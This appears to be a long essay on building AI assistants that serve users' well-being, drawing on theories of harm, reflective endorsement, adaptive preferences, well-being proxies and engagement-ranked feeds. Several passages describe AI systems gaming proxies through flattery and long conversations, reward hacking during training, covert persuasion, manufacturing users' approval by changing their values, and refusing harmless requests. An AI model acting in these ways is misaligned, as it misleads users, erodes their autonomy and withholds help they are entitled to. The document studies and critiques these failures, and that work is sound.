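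When a patient refuses treatment, preventing one harm can mean inflicting another. For example, a woman with advanced cancer might turn down more chemotherapy so that she can spend the spring at home. Forcing it on her would be coercion. The treatment might give her a few more months, with severe side effects, but it would not restore her health. An assistant could check that she knows about other treatments, including pain relief, and then help her arrange care at home.

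Death is widely feared, but it is hard to fit into an account of harm that counts only suffering. R. N. Smart pointed out that on such an account, painless killing would benefit the victim by sparing them future toothache and illness. To explain why someone who dies painlessly in their sleep is worse off, a hedonist has to count the pleasures they would have had. A desire theorist can point to most people's aversion to dying, but would also count the plans that death cuts short. A designer who includes death among the harms to prevent is therefore likely to need some view of what makes life good.

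### Positive and negative alignment

Laukkonen and colleagues think AI developers have concentrated too much on preventing harm, for example by training models to refuse dangerous requests, resist attacks and stay under human control. They call this "negative alignment". They want developers to keep these protections and add "positive alignment", which means building systems that actively support human and ecological flourishing. They compare the field to twentieth-century psychology, which learned to diagnose and treat many disorders but couldn't work out from this what a good life is.

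Laukkonen and colleagues picture a model's possible behaviour as a landscape. Failures such as manipulation and flattery are basins the model can fall into, and rules are hills that keep it out. Between these failures and beneficial behaviour is a large region that is merely "not-unsafe". A model can stay there indefinitely without breaking any rules, yet do its users little good. Positive alignment would add basins that draw the model towards beneficial behaviour. They suggest that this might also prevent flattery better than adding a new rule after each problem causes harm. They support the idea by analogy with studies in which positive psychology reduced psychiatric symptoms, but report no experiment that tests it on AI models.

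They also object that harm prevention depends on values that developers don't acknowledge. For example, a model might refuse to help build a bomb but agree to help make a factory farm more efficient, which implies a view about whose suffering matters.

Laukkonen and colleagues guard against paternalism mainly by letting users and communities choose the goals. A user could choose an assistant that simply follows instructions or one that helps them live up to their long-term aims. The assistant should admit uncertainty and point out trade-offs. They also want many organisations to offer competing sets of values for the same underlying models, so that a parent could buy a homeschooling package from an educational charity. They leave open when, if ever, an assistant may resist a request in order to protect the user's long-term flourishing.

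Someone who prefers to put harm first could start from two of their concessions: harm prevention has clearer and more widely agreed criteria, and it can arguably survive some central control, whereas positive alignment can't. An assistant with millions of users needs default settings for people who have never chosen a set of values, and a list of severe harms is easier to justify to them than an ideal of flourishing. The assistant still has direction in the "not-unsafe" region because its users tell it what they want.

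This reply is less convincing when the requests themselves contribute to the harm. If someone asks for praise every evening and gets it, they may slowly lose the ability to judge their own work. A defender of putting harm first can count that as a loss of competence, but then has to keep adding to the list of harms as people find new ways to use assistants badly. Developers could at least answer the charge of hidden values by publishing the list.

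### How harm prevention goes wrong

An assistant can refuse too many harmless requests. Suppose 10,000 people ask how much of a painkiller is safe to take, and ten of them are likely to misuse the answer. If the assistant refuses nine of those ten and 2 per cent of everyone else, it turns away about 200 people with good reasons to ask, and some of them may guess the dose. Laukkonen and colleagues report that models have gone from refusing almost no harmful requests to refusing more than 97 per cent, but that figure doesn't show how many harmless requests the models refuse.

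A focus on preventing harm can also protect people too much. If Ruth's assistant corrected every message she wrote in Italian, she would avoid some embarrassment but learn less. Woodard suggests that respect for liberty seems most important when people are doing well, while people who are suffering may need attention, intervention and care. A designer who thinks mainly about harm may therefore be more inclined to interfere, even though Popper hoped to avoid imposing values on people.

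Slow losses are easy to miss. Suppose Ruth finds it easier to chat with her AI assistant than to cross town to see her friend, and each week she spends 1 per cent less time with that friend than the week before. A warning triggered by a weekly fall of more than 5 per cent would never appear, but after a year she would have lost 41 per cent of that time. Comparing each month with the previous January would reveal the loss. Laukkonen and colleagues similarly warn that a system can obey every explicit rule and still weaken people's autonomy and their trust in each other.

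The most extreme failures come from minimising harm without limit. R. N. Smart imagined a ruler with a weapon that could destroy humanity instantly and painlessly. Since everyone would otherwise suffer at least a little before dying, a ruler whose only aim was to minimise suffering would have a duty to use it. Popper also had principles against tyranny and intolerance, but R. N. Smart thought that anyone who took the minimising principle seriously would have to let it override them. A later paper by his brother J. J. C. Smart, also called *Negative utilitarianism*, calls it uncharitable to read Popper as holding the view R. N. Smart attacked. A personal assistant could make a smaller version of the same mistake by talking Ruth out of wanting to speak Italian so that she could never be disappointed.

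Giving harm extra weight, instead of all the weight, avoids the worst of these results but causes another problem. Woodard describes an objection from Toby Ord about someone who is hungry but wants to see the end of a film. Suppose staying adds 4 units of enjoyment and 2 of discomfort, so the person gains 2 overall. If an assistant counted each unit of discomfort three times, it would score staying at 4 − 6 = −2 and tell them to go and eat. The person would then be worse off by the assistant's own unweighted measure of their well-being.

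### Harm as a limit

A designer can avoid many of these problems by setting limits on serious harms instead of minimising them. Among the plans that keep the risk of each harm below its limit, the assistant picks the one that best serves the goods the theories share. With G for how well a plan serves those goods, rᵢ for the risk of harm i and Lᵢ for its limit, the rule is:

choose the plan a with the highest G(a), provided that rᵢ(a) ≤ Lᵢ for every harm i

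Ruth's training shows how this differs from the alternatives. The figures are invented.

| Runs per week | Chance of a serious injury | Chance of finishing the half-marathon |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| Three | 4% | 60% |
| Four | 7% | 75% |
| Six | 20% | 85% |

An assistant that minimised injuries would tell Ruth not to run, and one that considered only the race would recommend six runs a week. One that prepared her for the race within a 10 per cent limit on injury risk would recommend four. It would have no reason to reduce her risk further by telling her not to run. If the limits also covered death, Smart's ruler could not use the weapon.

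The designer still has to choose a baseline for measuring risk. For running, it makes sense to count the extra risk compared with Ruth's present life, and to include the harm that too little exercise might do her. The assistant should judge a refusal to help the same way, by what is likely to happen to the person without its help. But if someone is already in severe pain, using their present life as the baseline would make doing nothing look acceptable. In that case the assistant should first offer help with the pain, which the person can decline.

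Among plans that meet the limits, the assistant still faces the trade-offs between goods that any list leaves open, so it might show Ruth several plans instead of one. Setting a limit also involves a trade-off. If the limit on injuries were lowered to 5 per cent, the assistant would recommend three runs a week instead of four. A hedonist who expected Ruth to be miserable while injured might want this lower limit, while an objective-list theorist who prized the achievement might accept six runs. Ruth could also set the limit herself, once she knew that a serious injury might keep her from running for months.

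## Deferring to what people endorse on reflection

Ruth can reasonably set her own limit on the risk of injury, because she would have to live with the injury. A designer could extend this to everything an assistant aims at by letting each person's considered judgement determine what counts as good for them. The assistant would then help a hedonist to enjoy life, an Aristotelian to develop their talents, and an ascetic to maintain their self-discipline.

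Haybron and Tiberius, whose proposal for governments Hersch criticises, defend a version of this strategy called pragmatic subjectivism. Subjectivists think that people's own attitudes determine what is good for them. Haybron and Tiberius argue that governments should act as if this were true, though they do not claim that it is. Their reason is that officials who respect people will promote only what those people could see as a benefit.

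They want governments to promote "personal welfare values", the values that people see as bearing on their own well-being. These are more stable than mere preferences and narrower than values in general. For example, Ruth might value keeping a river clean even if she will never visit it and doesn't think it makes her own life go better.

### Passing wants, settled values and informed wants

One evening, Ruth wants another episode of her crime series. To serve a passing want like this, an assistant only has to find out what she is asking for now. It could learn that from her requests and clicks, though people also click on things they later wish they had skipped.

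Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget all that and order fast food. The assistant needs to know whether she has changed her mind about her health or is just hungry. To serve her settled values, it would have to ask her at different times and in different moods, and notice which answers recur.

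Informed wants are harder to discover. The philosopher Peter Railton holds that what is good for a person must be something he would find attractive, "at least if he were rational and aware". An assistant that used this standard would have to predict what Ruth would want if she already knew what speaking Italian was like. Nobody can check this prediction by asking her, so a careless designer could attribute almost any wish to her.

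Reflective endorsement, meaning approval after informed and unpressured thought, is a practical compromise. The assistant gives Ruth the relevant facts, lets her think, and then asks whether she approves. She won't know everything, but the assistant can rely on an answer she actually gave.

### Two objections and a reply from respect

Hersch raises two problems for pragmatic subjectivism where theories of well-being disagree. The first is how to tell welfare values from other values. Haybron and Tiberius postpone this question because the most important welfare values, such as health and enjoyment, are easy to recognise. But some values are harder to classify, such as many parents' wish to put their child's health first. Hersch doubts that anyone can sort such values without relying on a theory of well-being.

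Second, he objects to the claim that people's welfare values are seldom radically mistaken, because only a theory of well-being could show when they are. Haybron and Tiberius could assume that people are always right, but that would make them ordinary subjectivists.

Even a subjectivist has to allow that people can sometimes be mistaken about their own well-being. Alwood (2023), in *Alienation, Resonance, and Experience in Theories of Well-Being*, imagines John, who is convinced that nothing benefits him unless it brings him closer to God. When one of his everyday desires is fulfilled, he insists that this did not benefit him. A desire theorist must conclude that John is wrong.

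The best reply is to base deference on people's authority over their own lives, not on the claim that they are mostly right. A surgeon needs her patient's consent even if she knows far more about the operation, because it is his body. An assistant can defer to Ruth for a similar reason. A company also has no standing to impose a view of the good life on millions of people who never agreed to it. Hersch himself observes that Haybron and Tiberius rest much of their case on deference to citizens' values.

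Respect also makes the first problem easier. The assistant can ask the parents whether they want their child to be healthy for the child's sake or their own. The parents may be unsure, and will answer using their own idea of well-being, but the designer doesn't have to supply one. The assistant can often skip the question, because people are entitled to ask for help with their children's health whoever it benefits.

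If we accept this reply, Ruth's approval is still a good reason for the assistant to follow a plan, but it may not be good evidence that the plan benefits her. The reply also assumes that the judgement is really hers, which is doubtful if hardship, the decision itself or the assistant has shaped it.

### Learning not to want

Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) is named after the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. People often stop wanting what they can't have, without realizing that this is the reason. Amartya Sen was especially concerned with people who have been poor or oppressed for so long that they ask for very little. He cited a survey carried out near Calcutta in 1944, the year after a severe famine, in which nearly half of the widowers described their health as ill or indifferent, compared with under 3 per cent of the widows. A government that relied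 on these answers would have prioritized medical care for the widowers, even though Indian widows were generally a very deprived group.

Elster distinguished this process from deliberately training one's own desires, as Stoics and Buddhists do. If an ascetic could have lived differently and taught himself to want less, his contentment is more clearly his own than if he had grown up with no other choice.

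An assistant can check whether someone's preferences have adapted to their circumstances by asking what they would want if those circumstances changed. Suppose Maya, who uses a wheelchair and pays £25 for taxis each time she goes out, says that she doesn't care for evenings out. The assistant could ask whether she would go if the trip cost £4, as it does for people who can use the bus. If she would, the problem is the fare. If she says no, she may still have lost interest because of the cost, and she would learn more from a few free journeys than from any question.

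If she makes those journeys and still prefers to stay at home, the assistant should believe her. Otherwise a designer could dismiss any modest wish as adaptation, and disabled people would have to keep proving that they are content.

### Choices that change the person who judges them

Some decisions change what a person cares about. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), L. A. Paul discusses the decision to have a first child. People can't know beforehand what being a parent will be like for them. Afterwards they judge the decision as parents, and most would not undo a decision that gave them a child they love. If they had stayed childless, they might have been just as glad of that. Asking them ten years later whether they endorse their choice would therefore not show which choice was better.

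A choice can also change someone so that they regret it. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from Parfit about Derek, whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. He isn't pursuing this ambition, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he became a poet, he would come to hate the life. If the assistant follows his current wishes, it will lead him into a life he will want to leave, but following the wishes he would have as a poet means ignoring what he now wants most.

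The assistant could suggest a reversible trial to Derek, such as writing two days a week for a year. Nobody can try out having a child in this way. Paul suggests that people facing such a choice ask themselves whether they want to discover what the new life is like and who they would become. An assistant can ask them that question and describe how parents and childless people have fared, without predicting which life they would prefer.

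### When the assistant produces the approval

An assistant that aims at approval can get it by changing the person. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He would rate the first at −100, but it would turn him into a conspiracy theorist who rates each later one at +100. If the system adds up his ratings, it does better by showing him three than none, and Bob would then approve of what it had done.

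Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding which of a person's changing preferences a system should serve. They find that each rule either allows unwanted influence or makes the system too cautious. For example, a therapy chatbot that served its user's original preferences could go on encouraging unhealthy habits of thought because the user approved of them at the start. The most cautious rule allows the system to act only if the person would prefer the result to inaction under every set of preferences they could come to have. In Bob's case, the system would have to do nothing.

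These examples are invented, but language models can be very persuasive. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared how well AI models and several groups of people, including champion debaters, could change British people's minds about policy. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the models moved it by 4.6 points more. When a model had to write as slowly and briefly as the debaters, it did no better than debaters who had practised against AI. The models' advantage therefore seems to come largely from how much information they can supply.

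Chatbots can also change moral judgements. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 people to rate how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale. A chatbot then argued for leniency about acts they had judged harshly and for strictness about acts they had judged mildly. Average ratings fell from 7.5 to 7.0 for the harshly judged acts and rose from 3.2 to 4.4 for the mildly judged ones. Both changes were still there two weeks later. Participants found this chatbot no more convincing than one that discussed neutral topics, so asking people whether they felt pushed may not reveal much. The chatbot always argued towards the middle of the scale, and some ratings might have moved that way anyway, but Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled this out.

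The best evidence against large effects in everyday use comes from *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026). They gave some of their 3,160 participants a chatbot that covertly argued against the participants' views on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, opinions had moved by only 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 after a single openly persuasive conversation. The covert chatbot had few chances to argue its case, since 40 per cent of its users never had a conversation that mentioned basic income.

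This is reassuring about hidden political campaigns but less so about personal advice. Someone who asks whether to leave their partner has already raised the subject, so the conversation is more like the open one. But they may have firmer views about their partner than about basic income.

Immediate approval is also a poor safeguard. *Who's in Charge?* reports that Claude users gave above-average ratings to conversations that risked distorting their beliefs, values or actions. Some users sent personal messages that Claude had written for them and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

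### Asking twice

A designer can make manufactured approval easier to detect by following a fixed procedure for important decisions:

1. Before the assistant gives any opinion, it asks what the person thinks and why, and saves the answer.
2. It presents the strongest case against the option the person now favours, at about the same length as the case for it.
3. It leaves the subject alone for a while.
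4. It asks the original question again in the same words, and then shows the person both answers.
5. The developer compares the change with changes among similar people who did not discuss the subject with the system.

The length of the arguments matters because Hackenburg and colleagues' evidence suggests that a model can win people over by supplying more information. It would be even better if a different system, or a person who disagreed, wrote the opposing case.

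Waiting removes some kinds of influence. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, had 200 Americans give advice on other people's dilemmas. Some first discussed the dilemma with a language model instructed not to recommend anything or promote any values. This group gave personal interests more weight, relative to social ones, than people who had only read a fixed list of considerations. The difference had almost disappeared by the next dilemma, which they handled without AI. Deliberate persuasion can last longer. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), 36 to 42 per cent of a conversation's effect remained after a month.

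A comparison group shows whether people would have changed anyway. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT every day for 28 days. The share who would choose AI for talking about personal issues rose from 31.6 to 43.2 per cent among those who had to discuss personal topics, and went from 20.2 to 19.0 per cent among those who had to discuss other topics. Without the second group, a developer might have attributed the rise to AI becoming more popular in general.

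Suppose Ruth rates three ways of seeing her friend from 0 to 10 in January, then starts telling her assistant about her day most evenings. In April she rates them again, and her answers conflict with the January ones. The assistant then makes the case for weekly lunches, avoids personal conversations with her for a month, and asks her to rate the three options again in May.

| Arrangement | January | April | May | May rating if 40% of the change remained |
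|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunch every Sunday | 9 | 4 | 7 | 7.0 |
| Lunch every other Sunday | 6 | 7 | 8 | 6.4 |
| Lunch once a month | 2 | 8 | 4 | 4.4 |

Asking Ruth only in April would have led the assistant to help her cancel most of her lunches, while keeping to her January answer would have meant ignoring anything she had learned since. Under Carroll and colleagues' most cautious rule, the assistant could not suggest either less frequent arrangement, because in January she preferred weekly lunches to both.

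The last column uses a figure from research on political persuasion to estimate what Ruth would say in May if the assistant's influence had partly worn off and she had thought of nothing new. Her May ratings for weekly and monthly lunches are close to these estimates, so they are weak evidence of reflection. Her rating for lunch every other Sunday is higher than in January or April, which fading influence can't explain. When the assistant asks why, she says she now likes to use some Sundays for long runs. A difference of a point or two could still be chance, so the assistant might suggest trying lunch every other Sunday for two months and then ask her again.

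If many users started seeing less of their friends and the comparison group did not, the developer should suspect that the product was the cause. Shi and colleagues suggest that an assistant could encourage people who confide in it to contact other people as well. But influence is not always bad, since a good Italian teacher also changes what her students want. It would help to show Ruth how her answers changed and which conversations she had in between, and to ask whether she is happy with how the change happened.

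### Where hedonists and list theorists would still disagree

Suppose the ascetic completes the procedure. He knows what pleasures he is missing, has read the best case for them, and gives the same answer a month later. A hedonist would think no better of his life. The underachiever might consider returning to the cello and choose television again, and an objective-list theorist would think no better of his life either.

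Supporters of these theories can accept that a person's response matters without accepting that approval determines what is good for them. Alwood argues that they can agree that nothing benefits people if it leaves them cold. A hedonist can therefore accept that cello lessons would do the underachiever no good if he felt nothing when he played. But the ascetic would enjoy a good meal even though he disapproves of enjoying it, so a hedonist would count the meal as good for him.

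Deferring to people therefore suits some theories better than others. A life-satisfaction theorist would accept nearly every result that people endorse, and an informed-desire theorist would accept those that they endorse with enough information. Hersch's own compromise makes endorsement only one of three requirements.

A hedonist can still agree, out of respect, that an assistant should defer to the ascetic. The procedure also takes the hedonist's view into account, because the ascetic hears the strongest case against fasting, which is largely a hedonist's case. If the ascetic still goes on fasting, the hedonist can believe the ascetic is making a mistake and still object if the assistant orders him food.

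## Choosing measurable proxies for one user's well-being

Asking someone to think a decision over and answer twice takes weeks, so an assistant can do it only for important choices. To learn from the many small things it does in between, it needs proxies, which are quantities it can measure when it can't observe well-being directly. Choosing a proxy is partly a choice of values. In *Fitting Science To Values And Values To Science*, Alexandrova (2017) argues that any method of measuring well-being assumes some view of what is good. For example, Daniel Kahneman and Richard Layard favour measures of feeling, while development economists typically favour consumption and access to resources.

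### Eight candidates

| Proxy | Theory it serves best | How quickly it responds | Cost in privacy | How a system could game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return visits and time spent | None directly; weak evidence of passing wants | Minutes to days | Low: the provider already has the logs | Draw out conversations or leave tasks half done |
| Ratings of replies | Desire theory, for passing wants | Seconds | Low, unless someone reads the rated conversation | Flatter the user and agree with them |
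| Choices | Desire theory | At once | Moderate: they reveal purchases and plans | Leave out options or set convenient defaults |
| Momentary mood reports | Hedonism | Minutes | High: they add up to a diary of feelings | Ask at cheerful moments or offer quick pleasures |
| Life satisfaction | Life-satisfaction and global desire theories | Weeks to years | Low: one general question | Persuade the user to expect less |
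| Later regret | Informed-desire theory | Days to years | Moderate: the provider must keep a record of its advice | Recommend only safe choices or hide what the user missed |
| Goal progress | Desire theory, and lists that include achievement | Weeks to months | Moderate: it reveals ambitions and failures | Steer the user towards easier goals |
| Behaviour outside the app | Objective-list and Aristotelian theories | Days to months | Highest: it can cover sleep, location and other people | Prompt empty versions, such as one-minute calls to friends |

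Return visits are the weakest of these proxies. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (2026) describes a method for choosing which versions of an assistant to test, based partly on whether users return within six hours. If Ruth's assistant gives her the wrong train time, she will probably return within that period to get the right one, and her return would count in the assistant's favor. The paper acknowledges that a return doesn't show whether the assistant was useful, and that the measure can reward needlessly long conversations.

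More thoughtful measures can also backfire once a system optimises them. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) tested several reward formulas for a mental health support assistant on simulated users. Some formulas led these users to ruminate and to disclose less, and the researchers considered those formulas too dangerous to try on real people.

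Life satisfaction is quick to measure. In *Life satisfaction and its discontents*, Plant estimates that the standard question takes 30 seconds or less. The Day Reconstruction Method, in which people divide the previous day into episodes and score each one, takes about 40 minutes. Plant rejects the theory that well-being consists of life satisfaction but still thinks the question is useful, partly because people answer it by their own standards. Their answers can conflict with their moods. One of Plant's examples is a struggling painter who is miserable but judges that life as an accountant would be worse.

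A person's regret depends on when they are asked about it. Plant also imagines a person who enjoyed and approved of their wild student days but later turned puritanical and decided their life had been going badly back then. A hedonist would trust the mood reports from those days over the later regret.

Behaviour outside the app is harder to fake than a rating, but recording it takes effort. In *When LLMs Can't Help* (2025), a seven-week trial of a nutrition chatbot, 81 people logged their meals daily in a separate app and completed a weekly mood questionnaire. They received weekly gift vouchers for taking part. Few ordinary users would keep such records for long without payment.

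### When choices are evidence of what is good for someone

Economists rely heavily on choices, and they don't have to be desire theorists to do so. Daniel Hausman argues in *Why Satisfy Preferences?* (2012) that the best reason to satisfy people's preferences is that they are sometimes good evidence of what will benefit them. On this account, choices are evidence of welfare when three conditions hold:

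1. The person has true beliefs about the available options.
2. They are a competent judge of what is good for them.
3. They are choosing for their own good.

In *Can an evidential account justify relying on preferences for well-being policy?*, Hersch describes how choices can fail these conditions. Someone might drink from a glass without knowing it contains arsenic. Someone else might give their sandwich to a starving stranger, knowing they will go hungry themselves. A smoker may know that smoking is bad for them and continue out of weakness of will, so the choice isn't aimed at their own good either.

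An assistant can often check whether a user's choice is good evidence of her well-being. Ruth's choice between two Italian teachers is better evidence after she has had a lesson with each. If she spends a Sunday helping her friend move house, the assistant shouldn't conclude that carrying boxes is good for her.

Hausman appeals to platitudes, such as that enjoyment is good for people and illness is bad for them, to tell when the conditions hold without adopting a theory of well-being. Hersch objects that platitudes support other measures in the same way. For example, most people would agree that we usually know how our own lives are going, which is a reason to trust life-satisfaction surveys. Platitudes can also show when not to trust a survey. Most people would agree that finding a small coin hardly improves a life, but in one experiment, people who had just found a dime on a photocopier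 reported being much happier with their lives as a whole.

Platitudes can therefore support two conflicting measures. Hersch's example is a study of colonoscopies by Donald Redelmeier and Kahneman. Patients' later judgements of the procedure correlated at only 0.03 with how long it lasted, but at 0.67 with the average of the worst pain and the pain in the last three minutes. A patient might therefore prefer a longer procedure with more total pain if it ended gently, while the shorter one would score better on moment-by-moment reports. An assistant could exploit the same tendency in how people remember by ending every conversation pleasantly.

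Hersch concludes that in such cases policy makers must commit to a theory, choose a measure for practical reasons such as cost, or give up trying to promote well-being. Sarch (2015) argues that defenders of the evidential view must still show that self-interested preferences are reliable evidence of well-being, or the best evidence available.

The objection is less damaging to a designer who never meant to rely on choices alone. Hersch accepts that agreement between several measures might justify more confidence in a policy. When the measures disagree, a personal assistant can show the user the results and ask what she thinks of them. Her answer wouldn't prove which measure was right, but the assistant could act on it out of respect for her.

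### Approval without lasting benefit

Three recent studies suggest that immediate approval is a poor guide to how people fare later. For *Who's in Charge?*, researchers at Anthropic and two other institutions used Claude models to classify 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could leave users with false beliefs, or in which users let the AI make value judgements or personal decisions for them. Severe cases of each kind made up fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle were moderate or severe cases, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software.

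Users' above-average ratings of these risky conversations come from a second sample, which contains more than 500,000 interactions rated thumbs up or thumbs down. But approval was well below average when there were signs, often users' own statements of regret, that they had actually acted or judged against their values, while it stayed above average when they had come to believe something false. People can't regret a false belief while they still hold it, so asking about regret later would miss some of the same errors that instant ratings miss.

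These ratings are limited evidence because users choose whether to give them, each one covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a different reply. The researchers also tested a preference model, which scores replies during training, on 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering replies. Choosing the highest-scored reply from as many as 32 did not substantially change the share of disempowering replies. Training with this model would probably not have made the problem much worse, but it would not have fixed it.

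In a randomised trial by the UK government's AI Security Institute, 2,302 British adults talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025, *People readily follow personal advice from AI*). Most discussed their health, career or relationships, while a comparison group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6 per cent of those who had discussed personal matters said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5 per cent of the hobby group.

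Luettgau and colleagues combined ten questionnaires into one well-being score. Immediately after the conversation, the advice group scored 0.09 lower than the hobby group, relative to their starting points. By the follow-up, it scored only 0.02 lower (plausible range 0.07 lower to 0.04 higher). People who followed the advice rated its value about one point higher on a five-point scale than people who didn't, but the same was true of advice about hobbies. A developer who saw only the advice group might have concluded that following personal advice made people feel better. The trial covered a single conversation, and because everyone used a chatbot, it can't show how either group would have fared without a chatbot.

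In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) distinguish liking something (enjoying it) from wanting it (being driven to seek it out). They adjusted a language model's internal activity to make five versions, ranging from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. For four weeks, 2,028 British adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday.

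On a 100-point scale, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones in the first session and 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. But over the month, people were about 6 points sadder when their conversations with the relationship-seeking versions ended, and at the end they were 5.8 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. These versions made no detectable difference to emotional health (0.00 standard deviations, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.05 to 0.05) or social health (0.04, from −0.02 to 0.10).

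Kirk and colleagues also report that 23 per cent of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. That is below the 28 per cent or so expected if the two trends were unrelated, since liking fell for about 41 per cent of people and wanting rose for about 68 per cent. The comparison between randomised groups is stronger evidence. For every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more showed this pattern.

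A developer who chose between these versions after one conversation would have picked a warm one. Mood reports after each session would have supported that choice, because the warm versions raised mood by 2.5 points more than the cold ones, although this advantage faded.

### How little one person's scores can show

Effects on well-being are often small. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a randomised trial of a well-being app for students, found improvements in loneliness and belonging with standardised coefficients of −0.03 and 0.04. Small effects can matter if millions of people use a product, but they are hard to detect.

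If a trial has two equal groups and the true difference between them is d standard deviations, the number of people needed in each group is about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

This gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference and, if there is none, a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm. For d = 0.05, n is about 6,300. If the researchers also measure everyone at the start, and those scores correlate at 0.7 with the final ones, they need about half as many participants.

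Comparing Ruth's scores before and after a change in her assistant can't reveal an effect this small. Even a large change in her scores may have nothing to do with the assistant. In Luettgau and colleagues' trial, about 6 to 8 per cent of people in each group crossed a clinical threshold for depression or anxiety or got reliably worse, whatever they had discussed.

A within-person trial, which doctors call an n-of-1 trial, compares someone with themselves. Suppose Ruth's assistant offers to remind her at ten o'clock to turn off the television. It reminds her in nine of eighteen weeks, chosen at random, and she rates her mood every evening. The random order makes a busy month at work less likely to coincide with the reminders. The same formula gives the number of days Ruth would need with the reminder and without it, if d is measured in standard deviations of her daily mood and each day is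 independent of the last.

| Size of effect (d) | People per group in an ordinary trial | Total time for one person rating one mood a day |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 63 | 4 months |
| 0.2 | 390 | 2 years |
| 0.05 | 6,300 | 34 years |

Eighteen weeks is therefore enough to detect a fairly large effect on Ruth's mood. In practice she would need longer, because good and bad moods tend to last more than a day. If her moods on consecutive days had a correlation of 0.5, the trial would take about ten months.

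Within-person trials also work only for changes whose effects wear off quickly. Ruth can't unlearn her Italian for a comparison week, and contacting her friend only in randomly chosen weeks might upset the friend. Ruth would know which weeks had reminders, so her expectations could affect her ratings, and she might tire of giving them. A developer can combine many users' trials to estimate small average effects and see how much people differ, but the average may not apply to Ruth.

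### Proxies that fail in different ways

Since every proxy can mislead, a designer should use several that fail in different ways, keep some out of training, and investigate when they diverge.

Ratings, mood reports and life satisfaction are all self-reports, so an assistant could raise all three by flattering Ruth. Flattery wouldn't increase the number of lunches she has with her friend, though nagging her to go might. The average of four equally noisy proxies has a quarter of the error variance of a single proxy if their errors are independent, but 85 per cent of it if the errors correlate at 0.8.

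Developers can keep some proxies out of training and use them to check whether the system has improved anything besides the score it was trained on. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), researchers trained a legal reasoning model with a reward for surface features such as citations and legal jargon. Over about 15,000 reward calculations, this reward rose from −0.5 to 1.7, while the true reward stayed near zero. According to *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), the usual training charts don't reveal this problem, so detecting it requires a separate evaluation. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tells developers never to evaluate a system only with the reward model that trained it.

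The paper *Position* suggests asking users who opt in, days or weeks later, how things turned out. Developers would use the answers first for evaluation and then, once validated, for training. That could greatly improve training, but developers would then need a new measure to check the results.

Even a measure kept out of training becomes less reliable if developers use it to choose between versions. If they test 20 equally good versions, the top score will average about 1.9 standard errors above the mean by luck. They should therefore test the chosen version again on new users, preferably with a measure they haven't used before.

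When one user's measures diverge, the assistant should ask the user about it before changing anything, because the divergence may be a false alarm. If an assistant checks six measures each month, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in any given month is about 26 per cent.

Suppose over three months Ruth rates her assistant more highly and finishes more Italian lessons, but her evening mood gets worse. The lessons might be too hard, the reminders might annoy her, or winter might be affecting her mood. The assistant can ask her, and can leave out the reminders in randomly chosen weeks. The developer can check whether other learners show the same pattern. If Ruth says the verbs are making her miserable but she still wants to speak Italian, both proxies may be accurate. A hedonist and a desire theorist would then disagree about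 what she should do, and more measurements wouldn't settle the disagreement.

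## Running a platform for well-being instead of engagement

If Ruth's mood gets worse while her Italian improves, an assistant can ask her what to do. A platform that picks posts for millions of people has to settle such conflicts in advance with a formula. Most social media companies built their formulas around engagement, measured by signals such as clicks, likes, comments and watch time. Some have tried to add measures closer to well-being. Companies that build AI assistants now face a similar choice.

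### How signals become an objective

When Ruth opens a social media feed, a ranking system predicts how likely she is to take various actions on each available post. It then scores each post, usually with a weighted sum of these predictions:

score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(comment) + w₃ × P(share) + …

Suppose a user has a 30 per cent chance of liking a friend's holiday photo and a 2 per cent chance of commenting on it. For a political insult, the chances are 10 and 8 per cent. If likes and comments both have a weight of 1, the photo scores 0.32 and the insult 0.18, so she sees the photo first. If a comment counts 30 times as much as a like, the photo scores 0.9 and the insult 2.5, so she sees the insult first.

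*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarises a workshop with staff from seven large platforms. Real ranking formulas often have hundreds of extra terms, and companies run experiments to choose between versions. Tests before launch typically last one or two weeks. Teams may also spend six to twelve months comparing users who got their changes with a group that didn't.

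Optimizing for engagement became the default partly because it keeps people on the platform. In 2020, when Facebook and Instagram gave some users a feed ordered mainly by date, those users spent 20 per cent less time on Facebook and 10 per cent less on Instagram over three months. Engagement data are also plentiful, while few people answer surveys. A company can train a model to predict how everyone else would have answered, but one platform reported a typical correlation of only 0.2 between predictions and real answers, which means the predictions account for about 4 per cent of the variation.

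Even a company that wanted only to please its users might optimize for engagement, assuming that people spend their time on what they value.

### When more use means less value

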